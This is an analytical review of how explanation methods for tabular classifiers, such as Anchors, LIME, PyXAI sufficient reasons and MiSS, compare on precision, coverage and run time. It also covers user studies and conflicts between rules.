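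Unnecessary conditions are a common reason for such losses. Takemura and Inoue compared two kinds of explanation from the PyXAI library for random forests. Direct explanations keep the conditions that the input meets on its way through the trees, while sufficient reasons drop those unnecessary for the prediction. Both almost always had perfect precision, but the sufficient reasons had fewer conditions and tended to cover more inputs. With boosted trees, Takemura and Inoue's own method had higher coverage on every dataset where they could run it, while Anchors was usually more precise. These two methods may be at different points along the same trade-off, so the results don't show that either found worse rules.

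The best rules depend on which conditions are allowed. In the disease example with age and weight, movable edges gave a rule with higher precision and coverage than the narrowest rule with four bins per feature. The threshold argument applies only to rules built from a fixed set of conditions, so new conditions can improve both scores.

Using several rules can also increase coverage without lowering precision. For (1,1,1), "A and B" and "A and C" are both fully precise, and each covers two inputs. Together they cover all three inputs that get the prediction 1. In 2016 experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, two well-chosen rules covered 65% of the input space for a classifier trained on Adult and 81% for one trained on a hospital readmissions dataset. However, remembering two rules takes the reader more effort than remembering one.

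### An input close to the decision boundary

How much coverage a user loses by demanding high precision varies greatly from one input to another. The two-condition rule "no capital gain or loss, never married" was enough to explain one low-income prediction on Adult. By contrast, the man whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57 needed a rule with nine conditions, which Ribeiro and colleagues give in full:

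- country: United States
- capital loss: low
- race: white
- relationship: husband
- marital status: married
- age: over 28 and at most 37
- sex: male
- education: high-school graduate
- occupation: blue-collar

The rule constrained all 12 features except type of employer, capital gain and working hours. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that almost any change to this input changes the prediction. A shorter rule would therefore cover many people whom the classifier puts in the other class, so its precision would fall below the 0.95 threshold.

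This rule is probably less narrow than its number of conditions makes it look. Husbands are married men, so adding "married" and "male" to "husband" excludes almost nobody. The rule may include these two conditions because the sampler can put "husband" into the row of an unmarried woman. If the classifier predicts a low income for such impossible combinations, the extra conditions raise the estimated precision while barely reducing coverage. The other conditions still make the rule very specific.

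A short rule can be precise even when the classifier's probability is close to 0.5. If a classifier assigned a probability of 0.57 to every married person, the rule "married" would have a precision of 1, because precision depends only on the predicted class. Whether a rule must be long depends on how many features can change, and by how much, before the predicted class changes.

### Comparing methods at equal precision

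If one method has higher precision and another has higher coverage, their scores alone don't show which finds better rules. One solution is to adjust the methods until they have the same precision and then compare their coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2018 to compare Anchors with LIME.

Simulated users saw an explanation for one validation row and used it to predict the classifier's output on a separate test set. Users given a rule from Anchors made predictions only for rows that satisfied it. One LIME user applied the linear model to every row, however far it was from the explained input. This user had complete coverage, but precision was 66% to 81%, compared with 93% to nearly 100% for Anchors.

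A more careful LIME user made a prediction only if the linear model's probability was above a cut-off. For each dataset and classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues set the cut-off so that LIME's average precision on the test set matched that of Anchors. The coverages were then comparable:

| Dataset | Classifier | Precision of both | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 95.6% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
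| Adult | Boosted trees | 96.2% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult | Neural network | 95.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Released prisoners | Logistic regression | 95.8% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Released prisoners | Boosted trees | 94.8% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Released prisoners | Neural network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending | Logistic regression | 99.7% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending | Boosted trees | 99.3% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending | Neural network | 96.7% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

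LIME had higher coverage in five of the nine cases and Anchors in four. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, which is fair overall, but the results were consistent within two of the datasets. LIME covered about twice as much as Anchors on Adult with all three classifiers, and Anchors covered two to three times as much as LIME on Lending.

The cut-offs ranged from 67% to 91%. Finding them required the answers for the test set, which a real user doesn't have, so the procedure favors LIME in one respect. Ribeiro and colleagues call this "cheating" and argue that LIME failed to outperform Anchors even with this help.

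But the procedure may also favor Anchors on Lending, where its rules were much more precise than the 95% threshold required. With logistic regression, LIME had to match a precision of 99.7%, which calls for a strict cut-off. At 95%, LIME might have covered many more rows, while Anchors might have covered no more, because its rules already had to meet only that threshold. The result of a comparison at a single level of precision can therefore depend on the level the experimenter chooses.

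Comparing the methods at many levels of coverage avoids this problem. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues varied the precision bound for their rules and the distance within which a simulated user applied LIME. They plotted precision against coverage for boosted trees on Adult and on the hospital data. At every level of coverage, the rules were more precise than LIME.

For Adult, this is the opposite of the 2018 result, most likely because of how the simulated user decided when to apply LIME. In the later experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a cut-off based on distance gave strictly worse results than one based on probability. They also balanced the data and changed the search for rules, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the coverage of a feature-weight explanation depends heavily on an assumption about when its reader will apply it.

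### When average coverage rises with the threshold

If the best coverage for each input cannot rise with the threshold τ, the average over the same inputs cannot rise either. The figures for *ReasonX* appear to contradict this. The October 2026 revision of the paper compares *ReasonX* with Anchors on Adult at thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. As the threshold rose, average coverage fell for Anchors but rose for *ReasonX*.

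The difference arises because *ReasonX* has only one rule for each input, the path that the input follows through the surrogate tree. Its minimum confidence is essentially a precision threshold. With a higher setting, inputs in less reliable leaves get no rule instead of a different one.

Suppose a tree has two leaves. One covers 60% of inputs with a confidence of 0.96, and the other covers 40% with a confidence of 0.85. At a confidence threshold of 0.80, every input gets a rule, and average coverage is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. At 0.90, only inputs in the larger leaf get a rule, so the average over inputs with a rule rises to 60%, although no rule has become broader. If inputs without a rule count as zero, average coverage falls to 36%.

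The rule lengths in the paper's first version confirm that *ReasonX* leaves inputs without a rule out of its averages. With a tree of depth 3 and a threshold of 0.90, 81% of inputs got a rule, and the average length was 2.975 conditions. A path in this tree has at most three conditions, so if the other 19% had counted as zero, the average could not have exceeded 2.43.

The same correction removes the apparent contradiction in coverage. For trees of depth 3 in the revised version, multiplying average coverage by the share of inputs that got a rule gives 49.2% at a threshold of 0.80, 49.0% at 0.90 and 48.6% at 0.95. Coverage across all inputs falls slightly as the threshold rises. The fall is small because the rules lost at higher thresholds were mostly narrow.

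The first version used higher thresholds and reported these figures for Adult:

| Threshold | Anchors, precision | Anchors, coverage | Anchors, conditions | Anchors, time | *ReasonX*, inputs with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.910 | 43.3% | 2.06 | 0.56 s | 81% |
| 0.95 | 0.944 | 35.2% | 3.04 | 0.94 s | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.966 | 27.3% | 4.55 | 0.97 s | 2% |

The Anchors figures show the expected trade-off. At higher precision thresholds, its rules were longer and had lower coverage, and it took longer to run. Its average precision was below the threshold at both 0.95 and 0.99, so some rules must have had precision below the threshold. A tolerance like the one in Seldon's code could explain this.

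The first version gives no precision or coverage for the rules from *ReasonX*. It prints the share of inputs with a rule (81%) in the same column as the coverage of Anchors (43.3%) and calls the two measures "non-equivalent but similar". But the 81% is the share of the 100 people tested who got an explanation, while the 43.3% is the share of inputs that a rule from Anchors applied to on average.

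The run times in the first and revised versions may not cover the same work, because the revised times leave out preprocessing and model learning, the steps before initialisation. In the first version, *ReasonX* took 0.83 seconds for initialisation and one query, with a surrogate tree of depth 3 for the whole classifier and no minimum confidence. Fitting a separate tree around each input increased this to 1.38 seconds. These times are similar to those for Anchors or somewhat longer, whereas in the revised version *ReasonX* is much faster than Anchors.

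## Comparing methods on all three scores across tabular datasets

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the coverage of Anchors and LIME at matched precision, which leaves out run time. Pareto dominance compares methods on all three scores without requiring anyone to decide how many seconds to trade for a percentage point of coverage. A method, like a single rule, dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose one method has a precision of 0.98, a coverage of 0.26 and a run time of 1.90 seconds, while another has 1.00, 0.33 and 0.0014 seconds. The second dominates the first, so on these scores it is the better choice whatever the user's priorities. If the second method's coverage were only 0.20, neither would dominate, and the choice would depend on what the user needs.

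A method can be useless even if no other method dominates it. For example, a method that always returns the empty rule covers every input in almost no time, so no other method can beat it on coverage or speed. Also, a method that dominates another on average scores may still give the worse rule for many individual inputs.

### Fourteen datasets and three kinds of tree model

In a study published in November 2024, Takemura and Inoue compared four kinds of rule on 14 public datasets with 270 to 299,285 rows. On each dataset they trained a single decision tree, a random forest and boosted trees from the LightGBM library. They split the data into five parts, used each part in turn for validation and resampled 100 inputs from it, giving 500 explanations per method for each dataset and classifier. They ran Anchors with its default precision threshold of 0.95.

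Their own method selects among the paths that the explained input follows through the trees, so the table calls its results path rules. The sufficient reasons come from PyXAI, which did not support LightGBM at the time. The fourth kind, PyXAI's direct explanations, has no comparable run time because the solver plays no part in it. For Adult, the averages were:

| Classifier | Method | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
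|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Sufficient reasons | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.0014 |
| Single tree | Anchors | 0.98 | 0.26 | 1.90 |
| Single tree | Path rules | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | Sufficient reasons | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | Anchors | 0.99 | 0.36 | 5.43 |
| Random forest | Path rules | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| LightGBM | Anchors | 1.00 | 0.01 | 27.92 |
| LightGBM | Path rules | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.35 |

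For the single tree, sufficient reasons dominate both other methods. For the random forest and LightGBM, no method dominates any other.

The other datasets mostly follow the same pattern. Anchors ran out of memory on Census, the largest, so it can be compared with sufficient reasons on 13 datasets. With single trees, sufficient reasons dominate Anchors on 11 of the 13. The exceptions are a chess dataset and one of congressional votes, where Anchors has two percentage points more coverage. With random forests, sufficient reasons dominate on only two, and on the other 11 Anchors takes longer but covers more.

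A correct sufficient reason always has a precision of 1, so the random forest's 0.99 probably comes from a small mismatch between the model the solver analysed and the one that made the predictions, for example in how they round the cut points.

### Why the ranking changes with the classifier

PyXAI builds its reasons from the tests inside the trees, such as "age over 30.5", rather than from exact values such as "age = 38", so a sufficient reason for a single tree can cover many people. On Adult, dropping the unnecessary tests from the input's path reduces the average number of conditions from 8.65 to 5.32 and raises coverage from 0.10 to 0.33.

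The fixed intervals that Anchors uses probably account for much of its disadvantage on single trees. On the ionosphere data, where all 34 features are numeric, its rules cover 4% of inputs and the sufficient reasons cover 44%. The gap mostly disappears on datasets where every feature is categorical. Anchors ties on the cars dataset, at 21%, is slightly ahead on chess and votes, and falls behind only on a breast-cancer dataset (38% against 45%), whose features are treated as categorical but are scores from 1 to 10.

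A rule guaranteed to have no exceptions needs many more conditions when the classifier is a random forest. The forests for Adult had 240 trees on average, and the average sufficient reason grew to 18.8 conditions and covered only 3% of inputs. Rules from Anchors, which allows rare exceptions, stayed at about three conditions. The difference was largest on a dataset of credit-card customers in Taiwan, where Anchors rules averaged 1.57 conditions and covered 61% of inputs at a precision of 0.99, while sufficient reasons averaged 42.56 conditions and covered 4%.

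Some of those conditions are redundant. Adult has only 12 features, so a rule with 18.8 conditions must test some features more than once. Takemura and Inoue switched off PyXAI's simplification step because their own method had none. Skipping this step lengthens the rules without changing their precision or coverage.

Both methods also took longer on the forest than on the tree, for different reasons. Anchors found rules of about the same length for both models, but each query to the forest had to pass through hundreds of trees, so the average time on Adult rose from 1.90 to 5.43 seconds. The solver's time rose from 0.0014 to 0.81 seconds, a factor of nearly 600, because a forest is a harder logical problem, but it was still faster than Anchors.

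Path rules lose precision because a path fixes the vote of only one tree, and the other trees can outvote it. If the classifier is a single tree, path rules have perfect precision.

The classifier also affects how consistent anchors are with each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats the 2018 Anchors experiments and looks for anchors that give different predictions but apply to some of the same inputs. Such conflicts appeared in every case, but were least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression.

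### Rules that cover only the input they explain

The LightGBM result for Anchors is suspect. On Adult, its rules averaged 93.6 conditions, although the dataset has 12 features and Anchors puts at most one condition on each column. The categorical features had probably been split into one yes/no column per category. The result on the cars dataset supports this explanation. Its six categorical features have 21 possible values in total, and the average rule had 20.5 conditions, so it fixed nearly every column.

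A coverage of 0.01 then probably means that the rule applied to nothing but the explained input. If Takemura and Inoue measured coverage on the 100 resampled rows, the lowest possible value is 1/100. In small datasets the same row must appear several times in the sample, which raises this minimum. With n validation rows, a row that appears at all appears 1 + 99/n times on average. The minimum closely matches the reported figures:

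| Dataset | Validation rows | Coverage of a rule that fits only one row | Reported for Anchors with LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 54 | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Ionosphere | 70 | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| Kidney | 80 | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Credit Australia | 138 | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| Adult | 9,768 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

After rounding, the two columns agree on 10 of the 13 datasets. Such a rule always has a precision of 1, so the perfect score for Adult does not indicate good performance.

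Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision guarantee may have forced Anchors to return more specific rules, and they describe LightGBM as the more complex model. Complexity is not a convincing explanation on the cars dataset, where the single tree, the forest and LightGBM are 97%, 98% and 100% accurate and so must agree on almost every row. Anchors explained the tree and the forest with an average of 2.2 conditions at a precision of 0.99, and most of those short rules should also have worked for LightGBM.

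The encoding can't be the whole cause either, because ionosphere has no categorical features to split and the rules still grew from 2.9 conditions for the forest to 31.1 for LightGBM. Anchors may have been comparing probabilities instead of classes. LightGBM's basic prediction function returns a probability, and two inputs rarely get exactly the same one, so a search that required equal outputs would have to fix almost every feature. This is a conjecture about the code, but it fits the one clear exception. On a dataset of autism screening results, a single cut decides LightGBM's prediction, so the model can return only two probabilities. There Anchors behaved as it did for the single tree, with 1.55 conditions and a coverage of 0.11.

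In these rows, the search failed to generalise, whatever the cause. This is only weak evidence that Anchors is unsuited to boosted trees, especially since it covered far more inputs with them in the 2018 experiments.

### The empty rule as a baseline

Path rules look good for LightGBM and poor for the random forest, but both impressions depend on how often the classifier predicts each class. The empty rule serves as a baseline, and its average precision is the sum of the squared class shares.

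We can use the accuracy figures that Takemura and Inoue publish to calculate how often the random forest predicts a high income in the Adult dataset. In Adult, 24% of people have a high income. The random forest finds 49% of them, and 82% of its high-income predictions are correct. It therefore predicts a high income for 0.24 × 0.49 / 0.82 = 14.3% of people. The empty rule, which has no conditions, would have an average precision of 0.143² + 0.857² = 0.75 and a coverage of 1. Path rules had a precision of 0.77, about two percentage points higher, but a coverage of only 0.14.

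On Census, the forest predicts a high income for only about 0.2% of people. Path rules reached a precision of 0.99 at a coverage of 0.27, but the empty rule, which covers everyone, would have a precision above 0.99. Sufficient reasons took 15.7 seconds each to reach a coverage of 0.12. With more memory, Anchors would probably have returned an empty rule in most cases, which would have been correct by its own criteria.

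On most of the other datasets, path rules for random forests are more precise than the empty rule. On the votes data, their precision was 0.91, whereas the empty rule would score about 0.52.

With LightGBM on Adult, the empty rule would have a precision of 0.68. Path rules raised precision to 0.87 with a coverage of 0.79. Given the class frequencies, the highest possible average coverage at that precision is about 0.78 if all rules are equally precise, so the reported coverage is at the limit. To reach it, the rules for low-income predictions must cover nearly everybody in that class, which rules with five conditions can do only if the conditions are very loose. One sample rule that Takemura and Inoue print for the same model, which describes the whole classifier, includes "hours per week at most 89.5", a condition that excludes hardly anyone. The scores are valid, but such a condition tells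 the reader very little about why a particular person got the prediction.

### Set-up time and unfinished runs

Takemura and Inoue timed only the search for an explanation. They left out preprocessing, training and tree processing, although they note that tree processing takes up a significant part of their method's time. Anchors has no such step, so the comparison favours path rules.

Their results for rules that describe the whole classifier give a rough idea of the missing time, because those times include extracting the rules from the trees. For the random forest on Adult, extraction and selection together took 68 seconds. If path rules need about the same set-up time once per forest, they save 5.28 seconds per explanation compared with Anchors and recover the set-up time after 13 explanations. The set-up would matter little to a bank that explains thousands of decisions, but Anchors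 would be faster for a single explanation.

In a follow-up study, *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) repeated part of the comparison without Anchors. They concede that the path rules lack logical guarantees and compute explanations that have them. They used 20 datasets, forests of 100 trees and a limit of 100 seconds per input. PyXAI found a sufficient reason for every forest prediction within the limit, while their new solver did so for 57.7%. PyXAI also found guaranteed explanations for every prediction of XGBoost, another library for boosted trees. A logic-based method could now fill part of the gap in the 2024 comparison.

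The averages that Takemura and colleagues give for forests cover only the inputs that each method completed. The researchers warn that the two methods may have completed different inputs.

### MiSS and four baselines

Xing and Lagniez tested their method, MiSS, on ten tabular datasets in July 2026. The classifier was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a random forest. To find the smallest set of features that reaches the precision threshold τ, MiSS lets a solver propose sets and tests them by sampling:

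1. Test every single feature.
2. Use all results so far to estimate how much each feature contributes to precision. The estimate comes from a linear regression that gives more weight to sets with more samples.
3. Let the solver propose a new set, with a preference for few features and for those with high estimates.
4. Sample the set's precision until the confidence bounds lie entirely above or below τ, or until the samples run out.
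5. If the set passes, look only for smaller sets from now on. If it fails, rule out the set and all its subsets. Then return to step 2.

The search ends when the solver proves that no smaller candidate remains or when time runs out. A faster version, MiSS*, returns the first set that passes.

The proof depends on the assumption in step 5 that any subset of a failed set also fails. Xing and Lagniez state this assumption, but it doesn't hold for every classifier, since adding a condition can lower precision. MiSS can therefore miss a sufficient pair of features inside a larger set that failed, though it won't miss a sufficient single feature this way because it tests each feature on its own at the start.

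If MiSS reaches the sample limit in step 4 before the bounds are conclusive, it accepts any set whose observed precision is at least τ. It therefore accepts borderline sets without the stated confidence.

The baselines were Anchors, LORE, SkopeRules and CORELS. These are the results for half of the datasets, as precision in percent, coverage in percent and run time in seconds:

| Dataset (features) | Anchors | MiSS | LORE | SkopeRules | CORELS |
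|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (16) | 98.1 / 50.5 / 0.04 | 99.8 / 51.0 / 0.62 | 98.4 / 50.2 / 0.05 | 98.4 / 50.2 / 0.05 | 98.6 / 50.0 / 0.02 |
| Breast (30) | 85.9 / 51.1 / 0.03 | 79.8 / 48.8 / 0.03 | 80.6 / 51.3 / 0.06 | 80.6 / 51.3 / 0.06 | 91.4 / 39.0 / 0.02 |
| Wine (13) | 90.1 / 47.1 / 0.04 | 91.9 / 50.4 / 0.02 | 90.5 / 48.7 / 0.06 | 90.5 / 48.7 / 0.06 | 98.8 / 48.6 / 0.03 |
| Vowel (12) | 68.4 / 42.9 / 0.16 | 77.3 / 36.5 / 0.68 | 65.9 / 41.7 / 0.05 | 69.0 / 39.7 / 0.05 | 75.6 / 31.1 / 0.02 |
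| Optdigits (64) | 74.6 / 46.5 / 2.23 | 81.5 / 31.0 / 34.92 | 71.1 / 46.5 / 0.08 | 73.2 / 44.5 / 0.09 | 79.3 / 27.6 / 0.03 |

CORELS has the highest precision on seven of the ten datasets, but it also has the lowest coverage on five of those, so it seldom dominates the other methods. If the scores are taken at face value, MiSS dominates Anchors, LORE and SkopeRules on Wine, but Anchors dominates MiSS on Breast.

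No method dominates another on Optdigits, a dataset of handwritten digits. MiSS scores about two percentage points higher than CORELS in precision and three higher in coverage, but it takes 34.92 seconds and CORELS takes 0.03, a more than 1,000-fold difference. MiSS* cuts the time to 11.99 seconds with almost the same precision and coverage. Optdigits has 64 features, which form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 sets of three, so proving that no smaller set works can take a long time. MiSS needed only 0.11 seconds on Splice, a genetic dataset with 60 features, so the number of features alone doesn't explain the long run time on Optdigits. Judging by the coverage, a single feature was usually enough on Splice.

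### What a coverage of 50% means here

Most coverages are close to 50%, the value the subset-based formula would give for rules with one feature. For rules with two features, it would give 25%.

The coverage figures can't be shares of rows. Optdigits has ten classes of roughly equal size, so rules with a precision of 75% could cover at most about 13% of rows on average, but the reported coverage for Anchors is 46.5%.

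If the subset reading is right, we can infer the length of the rules from coverage. If every rule had one or two features, a coverage of 39.0% for CORELS on Breast means that about 56% of its rules had one feature and 44% had two. The other methods on that dataset returned almost nothing but single-feature rules. CORELS may owe some of its higher precision to the extra conditions, so it makes a different trade-off between precision and rule length. On Wine, its rules were about as short as the others and still much more precise, which looks like a real advantage, at least on one small dataset.

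On this reading, all rules with one feature also have the same expected coverage, and only an empty rule could have a higher one. The differences between 48% and 52% are therefore mostly sampling noise, though a few longer rules may also contribute. Xing and Lagniez point out that MiSS has the highest coverage on Bank, at 50.97%, but differences this small don't show that one method dominates the others.

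Anchors normally adds conditions until a rule's precision reaches the threshold τ, but on Vowel its rules had a precision of 68.4% and, by the same estimate, one or two features. Either τ was low or something limited the length of the rules. For the three-dimensional shapes, Xing and Lagniez set τ to 0.85 and allowed at most five or six regions per explanation. MiSS has an average precision below 0.85 on four of the ten tabular datasets, so τ was probably lower there, or the final scores came from different samples than the test in step 4.

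LORE and SkopeRules have the same precision and coverage, to two decimal places, on eight of the ten datasets. The two methods find their rules in such different ways that 16 exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Xing and Lagniez may have scored only the features in each rule and ignored the cut points. Two methods that picked the same feature would then get the same score, even if the condition was "over 5" in one rule and "over 50" in the other. The two baselines may also have shared code or training samples. In either case, the two baselines in the table are not fully independent.

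### What a comparison has to report

The results for Anchors on Adult show how little a method's name and a dataset determine. All of these runs used a precision threshold of 0.95:

| Study | Classifier | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) | Boosted trees, balanced data | 0.962 | 0.097 | not reported |
| Takemura and Inoue | Random forest | 0.99 | 0.36 | 5.43 |
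| Takemura and Inoue | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 27.92 |
| *ReasonX*, revised version | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.30 |

Coverage varies by a factor of 36 and run time by a factor of about 90. Even the two versions of *ReasonX* differ, since the first gave Anchors a coverage of 35.2% at the same threshold. To find out whether such differences come from the method, the classifier or the measurement, a reader needs the following information:

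- The distribution behind precision and the one behind coverage, with the number of samples. A sample of 100 rows that includes the explained input can't show a coverage below 1%. The class shares belong here too, because they give the scores of the empty rule.
- The precision threshold, the failure probability δ and any limit on rule length. The share of rules that miss the threshold on fresh samples would show whether the guarantee held.
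- The number of inputs without a rule, and the number with an empty one. If one method leaves some inputs unexplained, the authors should also compare the methods on the inputs that all of them completed.
- The spread of each score across inputs and across repeated runs. Neither of the two main comparisons prints one next to its averages, so a difference of one or two percentage points is hard to interpret.
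- The hardware and the number of model queries. Xing and Lagniez list several run times of 0.01 to 0.03 seconds, where small differences in the code can decide which method comes first.
- The set-up time, separately from the time per explanation. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) does this for a method that first translates a forest into a logical circuit. Datasets with a slow translation did not always have slow explanations afterwards, so a single combined figure would have hidden where the time went.

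Publishing the scores for every input would let readers do most of these checks themselves. They could count how often one method's rule dominates the other's for the same input, instead of relying on dominance between two averages.

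## What the three scores do not measure

An experimenter can measure precision, coverage and run time without showing a rule to anyone, so a method could do well on all three while its rules mislead the people who read them. Most comparisons also score each rule separately, but two rules that score well may contradict each other.

### What readers do with a rule

In their 2018 study with 26 students, Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how well people predicted the classifier's output without any explanation, and how long they took. The students made predictions for ten new inputs after browsing ten unexplained predictions, again after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. Those who had rules for one dataset had LIME for the other. Precision and coverage in the table describe the students, since precision is the share of their predictions that were right and coverage is the share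 of inputs for which they made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Adult: precision / coverage / seconds per prediction | Released prisoners: precision / coverage / seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% / 79.6% / 29.8 | 83.1% / 63.5% / 35.7 |
| One from LIME | 68.3% / 89.2% / 28.5 | 98.1% / 55.4% / 24.6 |
| One rule | 100.0% / 43.1% / 13.0 | 97.8% / 24.6% / 14.4 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9% / 78.5% / 37.8 | 72.9% / 63.1% / 24.4 |
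| Two rules | 87.4% / 62.3% / 10.5 | 95.8% / 45.4% / 19.2 |

The students were faster with rules in every comparison, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. The two who expected to be more precise with LIME were more precise with rules.

Some of the results fit less well. On the prisoner data, where precision was tied after one explanation, students with LIME answered more than twice as often as those with a rule. On Adult, precision fell after a second rule. The oddest result is that precision after two LIME explanations was 72.9%, lower than with no explanation. A second explanation may have confused people, but chance probably played a part too. If the students split evenly, 13 saw rules for Adult and gave 130 answers, so a coverage of 43.1% means 56 predictions. Even 56 correct predictions would not quite rule out a true precision of 95%, and these came from only 13 people.

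Precision also ignores unanswered questions. Multiplying it by coverage gives the approximate share of all Adult questions that the students got right: 44% with no explanation, 43% with one rule and 61% with one LIME explanation. The rule helped only by stopping them from giving wrong answers, which made up 36% of the total without an explanation and 28% with LIME. A reader who can safely say "I don't know" is better off with the rule, but one who has to decide every case may not be.

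The students' coverage was also much higher than that of a typical rule, which applies to about one Adult row in ten. Unless they saw unusually broad rules, they must often have made predictions for people who didn't satisfy the rule. They could draw on common sense and the ten predictions they had seen earlier. Some may also have assumed that anyone who fails the rule gets the opposite prediction, which doesn't follow. The same mistake appears in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study that showed people Anchors rules for loan decisions. It describes such a rule as assigning an input to a class "only if" the conditions hold, which would make the conditions necessary, whereas Anchors looks for sufficient ones.

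### Newer studies with readers

A larger study suggests that rules help mainly while people can see them. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on two datasets, about wine quality and mushrooms. Participants saw a small decision tree, a list of feature weights, or a mixture of both. These explanations described the whole classifier, so the results apply only indirectly to local rules. Participants chose between two classes each time, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

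People who could see the tree were 78.7% accurate on mushrooms and 74.8% accurate on wine. When people had to remember the tree, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both. People who had learned the weights did about equally well with and without them on the screen. The better format also depended on the data. The visible tree beat the visible weights on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%), but remembered weights beat a remembered tree on wine (72.3% against 63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data are less linear and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller.

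Participants also had to alter one feature so that the prediction would change. On the wine data, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree. Precision and coverage would not reveal this weakness, because both concern inputs for which the prediction should stay the same.

Rules may also lead people to rely too much on a classifier. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often made users rely more on AI predictions, even incorrect ones. High precision does not prevent this, because a precise rule can explain a wrong prediction. Asking users how much they trust the classifier would not solve the problem either, because high trust in a biased classifier can mean that they have missed the bias. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying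 explanations of biased classifiers, including Anchors, and reports that comprehension and trust were inversely related.

The most informative fourth score would be how precisely people predict the classifier's output, but it would also be the most expensive. Bin Rawshan and colleagues paid each participant £7 for a session that took 51 minutes on average, so the 340 people whose answers they used received £2,380 for about 290 hours. They had to exclude another 300 who failed a comprehension test, so the results describe only people who understood the explanations.

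Simulating readers costs less than recruiting them. Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME using a simulated reader that applied every rule perfectly, which real readers don't. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a more realistic one, with limited memory and a preference for quick strategies. Its accuracy across the conditions of the prediction task correlated closely with the participants' accuracy (r = 0.91). However, they fitted it to each participant's own answers, so the correlation doesn't show that it could replace people in tests of a new method.

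### Precise rules that contradict each other

Two precise rules with different predictions can apply to the same input. In the three-feature example, with a precision threshold τ of 0.75, "A" is an acceptable rule for (1,1,1), for which the classifier predicts 1. "B absent" is an acceptable rule for (1,0,0), for which it predicts 0. The inputs (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) satisfy both rules, so someone who has read both can't tell which prediction to expect.

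The classifier gives each input only one prediction, so any input in the overlap must be an exception to at least one of the two rules. This limits the size of the overlap:

Pr[ z satisfies r₁ and r₂ ] ≤ (1 − prec(r₁)) × cov(r₁) + (1 − prec(r₂)) × cov(r₂)

In the example, both sides equal 0.25. Two rules that predict different classes, each with a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 10%, can share at most 1% of inputs. Rules with a precision of exactly 1 over all possible inputs cannot conflict.

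Ribeiro and colleagues thought conflicts between rules were possible but "unlikely", because of the precision guarantee and because their procedure for choosing a set of rules favours rules with little overlap. If a conflict did arise, they would alert the user and perhaps raise the precision threshold.

The rerun of the 2018 experiments in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* tested this expectation and found conflicts with all four classifiers on all three datasets. A solver checked every pair of validation-row anchors with different predictions. The table gives the conflicting pairs as a percentage of the pairs checked, with their number in brackets:

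| Classifier | Released prisoners | Lending | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31% (87) | 2.47% (384) | 4.03% (3,195) |
| Random forest | 0.25% (65) | 1.18% (207) | 3.27% (2,534) |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% (735) | 9.38% (54) | 7.86% (2,788) |
| Neural network | 0.52% (150) | 1.07% (66) | 3.61% (3,212) |

A low percentage can still mean many conflicts for each rule. The boosted trees on Adult had 565 rules, so each rule conflicted with about 11 others on average. For the random forest on the prisoner data, the average was less than one.

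These results show that conflicting anchors are common, but they do not show whether many people would encounter them. The solver counted a pair if any possible input could satisfy both rules. It excluded only contradictions within a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, so it would still count a pair that only an unmarried husband could satisfy. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote about actual test inputs, and they expected users to see a selected set of rules instead of every anchor for the validation data.

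Still, high precision gives less protection against conflicts as rules accumulate. By the same reasoning as for two rules, ten rules that each have a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 10% can conflict on at most 5% of inputs. With 200 such rules, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. A bank that explains every decision would soon have more than 200 rules.

On the loan data, logistic regression had eight times the conflict rate of the random forest, although the two were about equally accurate on test rows (83.5% and 83.6%). This doesn't fit well with the paper's suggestion that better classifiers lead to fewer conflicts. Broader rules are a likelier cause, because they have more chances to overlap, and logistic regression had the highest coverage of the three classifiers on every dataset in the 2018 results.

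Conflict would make a good fourth score if measured as the share of test rows that satisfy two rules with different predictions. It needs no model queries once the rules exist, and even the solver's check of all pairs took at most 11 seconds per case. The main work is computing a rule for many inputs, which most comparisons do anyway. Conflict should be reported alongside coverage, however, because a method can avoid nearly all conflicts by returning rules so narrow that each covers a single row.

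### Redundant conditions and known rules

A condition is redundant if the rule would work just as well without it. Some redundant conditions reduce coverage, like C in the rule "A, B and C" for the instance (1,1,1). Others, like "married" next to "husband", mainly make the rule longer and suggest that the classifier relies on a feature it may not use.

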